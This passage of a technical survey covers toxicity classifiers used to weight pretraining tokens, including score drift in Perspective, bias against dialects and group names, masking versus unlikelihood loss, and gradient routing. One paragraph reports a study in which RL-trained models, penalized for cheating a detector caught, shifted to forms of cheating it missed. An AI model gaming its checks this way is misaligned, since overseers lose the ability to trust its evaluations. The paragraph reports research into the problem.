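Perspective, which Jigsaw has offered free since 2017, became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter training data. Detoxify is the most used open alternative. Developers who filter web text also use FastText classifiers, which average the vectors of a text's words and short phrases and are fast enough for billions of documents. Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, comes with one. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) describes Dolma's classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3.

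| Classifier | Training data | What counts as harm | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 38 million records in 18 languages, from undocumented sources | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion | A score from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for attributes such as threats and insults |
| Detoxify | Comments from three public competitions run by Jigsaw | Jigsaw's categories | A score from 0 to 1 for each category |
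| Dolma's FastText classifier | Jigsaw's comments | Jigsaw's categories | A score that needs a threshold |
| Llama Guard 3 | Examples labelled under Meta's usage policy | 14 categories of risk, including weapons, privacy and intellectual property | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories |

Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues report that annotators could label a comment toxic if either was true. Detoxify depends heavily on single words. Its makers report in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that it scores "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" as 99.7% toxic.

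Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. The rude sentence near the end of the 1,000-character tomato comment would therefore not affect its score. Wu and colleagues' method, which rescores the text as each sentence is added, would give a reward of zero to every sentence past the limit.

### What the number means

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub comment, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalizes the scores on a collection that is half toxic and half not. The scores therefore don't measure how many people would object, how severe the harm is, or how common toxic text is in a real corpus.

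As with Rathi and Radford's token classifier, the even split makes scores too high for a corpus where harm is rare. Even if a score of 0.8 is exactly right for the balanced collection, in a corpus where one text in 100 is toxic, only about 4% of the texts with that score are toxic (odds of 4 × 1/99). A trainer who set each text's weight to one minus its score would still give all of these texts a weight of 0.2.

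Llama Guard doesn't output a score, but a trainer could use the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe". *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of safety models, avoids such probabilities because there is no clear evidence that they measure the likelihood of harm. Llama Guard's verdicts also don't always follow its written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard the rules of the social network Bluesky, and the model often failed to flag insults and profanity that the rules explicitly define as rude. Llama 4, a general model from the same family, followed the rules.

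### The same texts, scored twice

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured how much Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale. The original scores date from before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same texts again in February 2023.

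| | Original scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a score above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences with a score of 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences with a score below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. If a trainer had masked every prompt above 0.5, nearly half of the masked text would have returned to full weight after the updates. Most web text scores far below the threshold, so a smaller share of an ordinary corpus would switch.

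Many of the changes look like corrections. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with compound swear words that the older version had missed, but not all of those prompts were hostile. For example, "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60.

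The updates also changed published comparisons. HELM, a benchmark that Stanford researchers keep adding models to, ranked 37 language models by the share of their text that Perspective classified as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' text in April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old. The share changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Other models moved only because the shares of models ranked near them changed.

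UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring a few months later gave 23.6%. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large difference. Jigsaw had an announcement group for updates, but warned users that scores might change without notice.

Mixing scores from different classifier versions causes a further error. Researchers often kept the old scores for RealToxicityPrompts' prompts and computed new scores only for their models' continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made the models look less toxic than they did when one version scored both. Scoring half a training corpus before an update and half after it causes a similar error, since two identical sentences could then get different weights.

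### A sentence that crosses the threshold

Suppose a trainer masks every sentence that a toxicity classifier scores at 0.5 or more. If a 12-token sentence scores 0.52 with one version of the classifier and 0.48 with the next, the weights of all 12 tokens change from 0 to 1, even though the score fell by only 0.04.

Scoring individual tokens doesn't necessarily prevent small changes in a classifier's score from having large effects. Schouten and colleagues reduced false alarms from attribution methods by marking nothing in posts that the classifier called non-toxic. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop in a post's toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.48 would then remove every mark, even if the attributions clearly picked out one insult.

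### Perspective's closing date

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no migration help and names no replacement, mentioning only that various tools inspired by Perspective exist.

After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new text or repeat an earlier measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so new classifiers can at least be compared against a fixed set of scores.

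They argue that no available classifier both keeps its versions fixed and states clearly what it measures. Detoxify adopts Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 categories, but users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI could change the model without changing the name. Open models such as Llama Guard leave the definition to whoever writes the prompt.

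### How far classifiers agree with people and with each other

*Something Just Like TRuST* also tested Perspective on whole texts, using the students' labels and the threshold that worked best on separate validation texts, which was only 0.20. Perspective's accuracy was 0.50, precision 0.48, recall 0.77 and F1 0.59. Toxic texts make up 47% of the test set, so these figures imply that Perspective flagged about three quarters of the non-toxic texts. Labeling every text toxic would have given an F1 of 0.64.

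A RoBERTa classifier trained on the same students' labels had an accuracy of 0.79. That training gave it an advantage, and many of the texts were hard for Perspective because GPT-3 had written them to express hostility without rude words. But Perspective had drawn similar criticism before. The same paper cites 2021 work by Welbl and colleagues, who found only a moderate correlation between Perspective and human judgments. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human labels for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

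Classifiers also disagree with each other. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 groups with a fixed set of insults and calls to action, and scored them with seven systems. The average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for the moderation service of Mistral, a French AI company. Because the systems use different scales, the averages alone don't show that the systems would make different decisions.

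The cut-offs also differ. Mistral's service flagged sentences above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. The researchers inferred both values from the results, because neither company explains its choice. A threshold is therefore only useful for the classifier it was tuned on. Wang and colleagues' thresholds of 0.0001 for masking and 0.99 for unlikelihood loss might select completely different text with another classifier.

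Fasching and Lelkes built their sentences from templates and had no human labels for them. Stranisci and colleagues used real web sentences to compare four pretraining filters with three safety models, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard agreed less with both (0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard). On sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, so part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm.

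Dolma's classifier agreed only weakly with all three. It flagged a sentence about doctors scraping skin to examine a wart that Llama Guard and MD-Judge classified as safe. A trainer who replaced one of these classifiers with another would change the weights of many tokens without intending to change what the model learns.

The researchers also had two linguistics students decide whether 500 of the sentences should be removed. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the safety models flagged. These figures probably overstate the error rates, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other only modestly (kappa = 0.46).

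### Dialects and the names of groups

Some errors mostly affect particular groups. Hartmann and colleagues review studies in which Perspective gave higher scores to African-American English, content by or about LGBTQ people, and slurs that the targeted group uses for itself. In an early test by Jigsaw, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The errors also vary by language. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English, and German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages.

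Training data can cause this bias even when every label is correct, just as a group's name can get a high log-ratio score because it is more common in toxic comments. In TRuST's human-labelled texts, 75% of those about Black people are toxic, compared with 48% of all texts and 33% of those about Native Americans. Biased annotators can also cause it, but Jigsaw hasn't published enough about its annotators for outsiders to separate the two causes.

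Stranisci and colleagues compared how often several systems flagged sentences that mention different groups. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged.

| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |

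All of these sentences had already triggered at least one of the four filters, so the rates would be far lower in ordinary text. The comparison also doesn't show that the group names caused the flags. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, but the list of sexual words matched 99.3% of them. Many of those sentences probably come from pornography or advertisements for sex, and the systems may have reacted to the sexual content.

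Experiments that change only the group or the speaker avoid this problem. Fasching and Lelkes found that the same hateful sentences about "woke people" scored an average of 0.943 with Mistral's service and 0.417 with OpenAI's. They also found that Perspective gave friendly sentences about "stupid people" an average score of 0.596. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, either by stating it or by using a dialect. This changed some of the hate speech labels that four language models gave. The frequency of changes varied by ethnicity, and the larger models changed their labels less.

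Updates can reduce such bias. Among the prompts that Perspective stopped scoring as toxic between 2020 and 2023, the words "black" and "white" were especially common. A trainer who still uses the 2020 scores therefore keeps some false alarms that Jigsaw later corrected.

### Keeping the scores stable

The simplest protection against drift is to use a classifier whose weights the trainer can download and keep. The same file will give the same scores next year, apart from tiny numerical differences. An open model's name isn't enough to identify it, because its developers can replace the weights. Detoxify's developers did this with its multilingual model in October 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Detoxify*, a copy of the project's notes. The trainer has to record the exact file and, for a model like Llama Guard, the exact prompt.

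Using a fixed classifier makes training runs comparable, but the classifier gradually misses more harmful text. *HateBench* (2025), which tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models, found that the detectors do worse on text from newer models. New slurs cause the same problem in human writing.

Stored scores remain useful even when the classifier disappears. One byte per token for Marin's 25 trillion tokens would take about 25 terabytes, roughly a fifth of the uncompressed text. The trainer should store the raw scores, with their date and classifier version, instead of the finished weights, so that the threshold can still change later. Stored scores can't cover text added to the corpus afterwards, and for Perspective there will be no consistent way to score that text.

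Graded weights keep a small change in score from moving the weights in the 12-token sentence from 0 to 1. If the weight is one minus the score, they go from 0.48 to 0.52, and under Korbak and colleagues' formula with β = 0.5, they go from 0.35 to 0.38. Large changes in score still change the weight a lot. For example, the prompt about arthropods would go from 0.16 to 0.89.

Graded weights do not reduce the average drift either. On RealToxicityPrompts, the average weight would have risen from 0.71 to 0.81. With masking above 0.5, it would have risen from 0.78 to 0.88, the same increase concentrated on fewer prompts. Like the log-ratio scores, graded weights let a slight bias against a dialect reduce what the model learns from everything written in it.

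Combining several classifiers can cancel errors that they don't share. If three classifiers each misclassify 20% of texts, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misclassifies 10.4%. If they all make the same errors, the vote still misclassifies 20%. Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining classifiers to reduce differences between groups, but they didn't test any combinations.

Taking a vote among Perspective, Detoxify and Dolma's classifier would probably help little, because all three depend on Jigsaw's labels. Classifiers from different developers can also share errors. The three safety models that Stranisci and colleagues tested come from developers on different continents, but all three flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people. Averaging scores instead of counting votes requires a common scale, because Mistral's service scored nearly every hateful sentence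 close to 1, while OpenAI's scores varied widely.

For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a reference set, a fixed group of texts to rescore every time. If its scores change, they recommend that the maintainers rescore everything. The same check would work for a corpus, but the choice of texts matters. If an update moves one sentence in 1,000 across the threshold, a random set of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected sentences. A set with many sentences near the threshold, as well as sentences containing group names, dialects and technical words, is much more likely to reveal a change.

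Trainers can use a reference set to detect drift but not to undo it. After an update like Perspective's, they could lower the threshold until the classifier flagged as many texts as before, but some of the flagged texts would be different.

The reference set should also have human labels, because otherwise the trainer can see that the scores changed but not whether they improved. Each text needs several raters, and the trainer should keep all of their answers. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. When raters split evenly on a comment, a classifier that scores it 0.52 in one version and 0.48 in the next may not be wrong either time.

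## How span errors become wrong training weights

A scorer can miss a harmful token or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Drifting classifiers, vague definitions and split votes among raters all lead to one of these errors. A miss has the same effect whichever loss the trainer uses for flagged tokens, because the missed token keeps its full weight and the language model learns to generate it. The effect of a false alarm depends heavily on that loss.

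### How hard each loss pushes

A language model computes a raw number z, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p = exp(z) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training moves each logit against the slope of the loss. When z rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the slopes for the token that comes next in the text are

ordinary loss, −log p: −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

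unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p): 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p

Ordinary training pushes the token's logit up with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. Masking doesn't push it, and unlikelihood loss pushes it down with strength p.

Suppose a model gives "of" a probability of 0.95 after "a piece". If a false alarm masks this "of", the token loses only a 0.05 upward push on its logit. With unlikelihood loss, the same false alarm pushes the logit down by 0.95, and it takes about 19 ordinary examples to make up for that. A slur with a probability of 0.01 gets a downward push of only 0.01. Unlikelihood loss therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, which are mostly ordinary words in ordinary phrases.

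It's also possible to work out where the pushes balance. Suppose a token comes next in a fraction π of the cases where a certain context occurs, and the scorer flags a fraction q of those cases but never flags the alternatives. With unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to fit this context separately from all others, the token's probability settles at

masking: p = π(1 − q) / (1 − πq)

unlikelihood loss: p = π(1 − q)

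If "of" always follows "a piece" (π = 1), masking leaves its probability at 1 as long as some cases remain unmasked, while unlikelihood loss reduces it to 1 − q.

Masking isn't always harmless, though. Suppose the name of an ethnic group comes next 10% of the time in some context, and the scorer wrongly flags half of those cases. Masking lowers the name's probability to 5.3%, close to the 5% that unlikelihood loss would give. The masked cases don't directly penalize the name, but the model still trains on all the alternatives, which gain probability at its expense. If the scorer instead flagged every token in this context at the same rate, masking would reduce the amount of training data but leave the probabilities unchanged. So false alarms under masking only reduce the training signal if they are scattered rather than concentrated on the same word.

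Wang and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on invented profiles of authors and flagging every occurrence of the authors' names. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used a name from the profiles in 34.3% of its answers to questions about the authors. With masking the figure was 4.1%, and with unlikelihood loss it was 1.5%. The masked model had learned to write "she" or leave out the subject, although its training never penalized the names. It still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning. The flags were correct here because the aim was to suppress the names, but a toxicity scorer that always flagged the name of a religious group would probably suppress that name by mistake in much the same way.

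### When harmful tokens are rare

Suppose a scorer catches 80% of harmful tokens and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million tokens when 1% are harmful and when 0.1% are.

| | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tokens | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful tokens caught | 8,000 | 800 |
| Harmful tokens missed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Harmless tokens flagged | 9,900 | 9,990 |
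| Precision | 45% | 7% |

A precision of 7% can be acceptable for masking if the false alarms are scattered. In both columns, the language model loses 1% of the training signal from harmless tokens and no longer learns from 80% of the harmful tokens.

With unlikelihood loss, the second column is a serious problem. The trainer pushes down about 12 harmless tokens for every harmful one, and it probably pushes the harmless ones harder. If the model gives the falsely flagged tokens an average probability of 0.4 and the harmful ones 0.1 (invented figures), the total push against harmless text is about 50 times the push against harmful text. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the scorer could flag only about one harmless token in 11,000.

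The two losses therefore need different thresholds. Suppose the score s is the true probability that a token is harmful. Flagging the token is worthwhile when the expected cost of leaving it in, s × C_miss, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − s) × C_false. This gives the threshold

τ = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is about 0.09 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for masking, and about 0.91 if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, which is plausible for unlikelihood loss. These thresholds are only right if the scores are accurate probabilities for the corpus, and many toxicity classifiers' scores are not.

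### Errors at the edge of a span

A scorer can find a harmful phrase and still get its boundaries wrong. If the gold span in "You are a piece of crap" is "piece of crap" and a tagger marks only "piece of", the trainer masks the loss on those two words but keeps them as context. The model then learns at full weight to write "crap" after "You are a piece of", and anyone who later types those words gets the insult. Marking only "crap" would be better, because the model would then learn what follows "piece of" from phrases such as "piece of cake". But character-level F1 is higher for marking "piece of" (0.76) than for marking "crap" (0.47).

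Marking the whole phrase is right for masking but not for unlikelihood loss. The "of" lies inside a correct gold span, yet it gets a downward push of about 0.95, which also makes the model worse at "piece of advice". The phrase labels of Rathi and Radford, such as "insert the catheter", suit masking and removal, but reusing them with unlikelihood loss would teach the model to avoid "the" after "insert". Trainers using unlikelihood loss should cut each span down to its decisive words.

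A tokenizer may also split one insult into several tokens, such as "scum" and "bag". If the scorer flags only "scum", the model still learns to complete the word when someone else begins it, and if it flags only "bag", the model still learns to begin the word. Flagging every token that overlaps a marked span doesn't help if the span covers only part of the word, so the trainer has to extend spans to whole words first.

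Cutting up text can also create errors. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that stopping a text after a fixed number of tokens can leave a word fragment such as "ass" at the end, which can wrongly trigger a toxicity classifier. Trainers usually cut documents into passages of equal length, so they should score the text before cutting it.

Scoring whole sentences causes the largest boundary errors, because all the tokens in a sentence cross the threshold together. If a 20-token sentence contains a one-token insult, only 5% of the flagged tokens are harmful, even when the classifier judges the sentence correctly.

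### Masking and unlikelihood loss on the same posts

Wang and colleagues, who call their method SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), compared the two losses on sentence scores. They repeated the last 1,020 training steps, about four billion tokens, of OLMo 1B, an open model whose original training data had been filtered for toxicity. They replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter of Dolma, OLMo's corpus. They then scored each sentence with Dolma's FastText classifier and divided the sentences into three bands by score.

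| Sentence score | Reddit tokens, in millions | Masking version | Unlikelihood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 97 | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| 0.0001 to 0.99 | 81 | Masked | Ordinary loss |
| Above 0.99 | 34 | Masked | Unlikelihood loss |

They had also tried unlikelihood loss on the middle band, but penalizing that much normal text made the model slightly worse. A classifier is least sure about the middle band, so that band probably contains most of the false alarms.

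The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen. Lower is better.

| What the model learned from the Reddit documents | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original OLMo 1B) | 18.78 |
| Only the lowest band, with the other sentences left out | 17.19 |
| All three bands with ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masking version | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood version | 17.91 |

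The model trained with masking had the lowest perplexity, even though masking excluded more than half of the Reddit tokens as targets. Its lead over the model trained only on the lowest band is within the margin of error.

Unlikelihood loss erased nearly half of the masking version's improvement over the original model. The fairest comparison for the unlikelihood model is the model that used ordinary loss on all three bands, since they differ only in the loss they use on the top band. That band holds less than 1% of the four billion training tokens, but using unlikelihood loss on it raised perplexity by 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss moved the model away from text that resembles Reddit, even when that text is harmless. Sentence scores would be expected to have this effect, because most words in a sentence scoring above 0.99 are ordinary words that Reddit users write all the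 time. All the models had nearly the same perplexity on ordinary Dolma text, so the damage was limited to the kind of text that contained the flagged sentences.

The amount of flagged text also matters. In a smaller run of one billion tokens, the researchers varied the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. As the amount grew, the masked model became better at recognising toxicity, while its own writing became only slightly more toxic. Unlikelihood loss did well with small amounts of toxic text, but masking made better use of large amounts.

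These experiments provide little evidence about harmful text that the classifier missed, because Perspective, which measured the toxicity of the models' writing, shares its origins with Dolma's classifier. Any kind of insult that both fail to detect would have stayed in training at full weight without showing up in the results.

### Flipping labels at random

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors weaken a filter. They measure a filter's effect as a slowdown in compute. The slowdown is 1,000 if a model trained on filtered text predicts medical text only as well as one trained on unfiltered text with a thousandth of the compute. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, and filtering whole documents gave about 30.

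They then took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one, from medical to non-medical or the other way, with probability r. The classifier agrees with the labels from the sparse autoencoder on a fraction a = 0.89 of tokens. After flipping, a label is right if the classifier was right and the label stayed the same, or if the classifier was wrong and the label flipped. The error rate is therefore

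error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89, the error rate is 0.11 + 0.78r, so flipping 10% of the labels raises it from 11% to 18.8%. The researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the labels were nearly as good as the classifier could make them, but adding errors to labels that were already bad made little further difference.

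Proportions may explain part of this. If a filter lets through 1% of the medical text, another 1% doubles the amount the model can learn from, but another 1% adds little if the filter already lets through 40%. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error, because flipping both releases medical tokens and flags harmless ones. Most tokens aren't medical, so most of the flips were false alarms.

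### Aiming for high recall

If misses cause the damage, the trainer can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Rathi and Radford tried this with masking. Large enough models trained with lower thresholds came closer to the ideal of predicting medical text badly and other text well. Their explanation is that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains.

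The drawback is that performance dropped on everything, including non-medical text. Other filters can remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a published classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its target with a precision of only 44%. It removes more than 8% of the training data, and over half of what it removes isn't the target.

Filtering had a larger downside in a 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues. They trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. The table shows how many documents remained and how often the models wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a prompt.

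| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic at least once, toxic prompts | Toxic at least once, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

According to earlier research, only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents to deal with a problem found mostly in that 0.6%, and the model still wrote toxic text for 41% of the toxic prompts. Filtering also raised the models' loss on ordinary text. Masking individual tokens should waste much less text, but a low threshold creates the same kind of trade-off. A low threshold is also a poor choice with unlikelihood loss, because each extra false alarm would train the model to make harmless text less likely.

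### Why real errors are not random flips

Random flips spread errors evenly over all tokens, but real scorers repeat the same mistakes. Rathi and Radford describe their token labels as noisy in systematic ways. Random flips could therefore overstate or understate the damage from real errors.

Random-flip experiments probably overstate the damage from errors on borderline tokens. A decent medical classifier rarely misses "catheter" and more often misses words such as "hygiene", which teach a model little medicine. Random flipping lets both kinds of word through at the same rate. This may be one reason why there was a large slowdown despite the classifier's original errors, while a few added flips did so much harm.

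Token-level recall overstates how well a scorer works when its misses are concentrated in one kind of passage. Suppose two scorers both have a recall of 80%. The first misses tokens at random, so the chance that it misses all of a passage of ten harmful tokens is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The second catches everything except one kind of passage, such as threats written in slang, which makes up a fifth of the harmful text. A model trained with the second scorer is therefore trained on complete examples of those threats. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some French from short French quotations in English documents, so a modest number of intact passages can be enough to teach a model something.

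In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on tasks where the models could cheat, with a detector that recognised some forms of cheating and never others. When they penalized the detected cases or left them out of training, the models stopped cheating in the detected ways and cheated in the undetected ones instead. This is less of a risk with a corpus, because the people who wrote it are not adapting to the scorer while the model trains. But any text the scorer never flags still stays in the data at full weight, as the undetected cheating did in these tasks.

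Mathematical guarantees for noisy labels tend to ignore the difference. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, study the fine-tuning of models on instructions, where the problem is uninformative tokens, not harmful ones. They treat the choice of which tokens to learn from as a set of labels, a fraction η of which are wrong. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the trained model's error is at most

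η + √(2 log(4/δ) / M)

where M is the number of tokens. With a billion tokens and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.0001. A noise rate of 1% therefore contributes about 100 times as much, and adding more data doesn't reduce it. But η is a single number, which counts a miss the same as a false alarm and a scattered error the same as a blind spot. The proof also assumes that the training examples are independent. In practice nobody knows η either. Pang and colleagues know of no workable way to estimate the noise rate of token labels, and simply keep a fixed share of the tokens.

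For a realistic test, a trainer could remove the labels for one whole type of harm instead of the labels on random tokens, retrain, and check what the model does with that type.

### Dialects and the names of groups

The best-documented systematic errors are false alarms on text by or about minorities. Two studies from 2021 showed that these errors carry over into language models.

Welbl and colleagues found that removing toxic text reduced their models' coverage of text about marginalized groups and text in those groups' dialects. They report this loss for positive as well as negative text, so a filtered model becomes worse even at writing positively about a group.

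In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One of them, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities, which adds 0.74 and 1.46 to the loss per token, respectively. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi, another of the four methods, at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English.

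Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the models' continuations of tweets. All the detoxified models went off topic more often when the tweet was in African-American English. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which dialect and identity words are associated with the toxic label. Only one of the four methods trains the model further, on comments labelled non-toxic. The other three, including PPLM and GeDi, steer or select its output. The perplexity figures for PPLM and GeDi are therefore evidence about biased classifiers in general, but they don't measure the effect of biased token weights.

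Low thresholds probably make the problem worse. If a classifier scores text in a dialect at 0.06 instead of 0.04, a threshold of 0.5 still keeps that text, but Welbl and colleagues' strictest threshold removes every document in the dialect. Lowering the threshold to miss less harmful text thus turns a small bias into systematic false positives, the case in which masking lowers the probability of particular words.

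Newer studies find that filters still have this side effect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and tests the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful text but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that open pretraining corpora often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language. It also notes that the word blocklist used to filter C4 is known to remove a disproportionate share of text in this dialect.

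The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues shows errors in both directions. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of the sentences that mention Western Europeans and about 26% of those that mention other regions. If a trainer masked the flagged sentences, the language model would learn from over 93% of the first set and about 74% of the second. The gap would be smaller in ordinary text, as with the audit's other figures. MD-Judge also found 2,948 sentences with toxic or demeaning content that all four filters had passed.

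The students who reviewed 500 of the audit's sentences would keep 76 for their practical information, 54 because they express a political view, and 37 because they represent a group. A model loses this kind of content to false alarms.

A model trained with masking might still understand a dialect that it has learned not to write, just as Wang and colleagues' masked models recognised toxic text without writing much of it. Nobody has tested this for dialects. Even if it is true, speakers would still lose something if the model understood them but always answered in another variety.

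### Sending updates to a removable part of the model

Some researchers reply that training can tolerate incomplete labels. Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), uses a label to decide which parameters a token updates, whereas masking uses it to decide whether the model learns from the token at all. The trainer sets aside some of the network's parameters and lets text flagged as harmful update only those. Unflagged text updates the whole network as usual. After training, the trainer deletes the parameters that were set aside.

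Cloud and colleagues expect this to work even when the scorer misses a lot of harmful text, because of an effect they call absorption. The labelled examples train the removable part to recognise and predict harmful text. That part then predicts missed examples fairly well too, so the loss on them is small and the rest of the network learns little from them. With masking or filtering, the whole model learns from missed examples because there is no removable part to absorb them.

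One of their tests used very crude token labels. They trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed the updates only for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". They deleted the removable part, repaired the model with a little ordinary training, and then tried to teach it the subject again from two examples. Its loss on hazardous biology text remained 0.182 above the original, while its loss on general text was only 0.032 above. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the result, so the effect had spread to unlabelled words. The effect was modest, though, and deleting the removable part had badly damaged the model's general ability before the repair.

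In a second test, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write stories about forests and trees. When the labels covered every such story, filtering was the benchmark. When some lacked labels, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text was routed.

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens), the final model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% for miss rates of up to 40%, and it was lower in larger models. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally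 from everything the filter misses.

They also varied the rates of misses and false alarms together. Routing removed more Spanish than filtering at nearly every combination, except when the labels caught all of it, but its loss on English was usually higher. In another experiment, they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from a real topic classifier instead of artificial errors. Routing again gave a better balance than filtering between removing the target and keeping the rest. Making up the general knowledge it lost would take 5% or 6% more compute. But their largest model had only 254 million parameters, and Spanish and biology are both easier to tell from the surrounding text than insults are.

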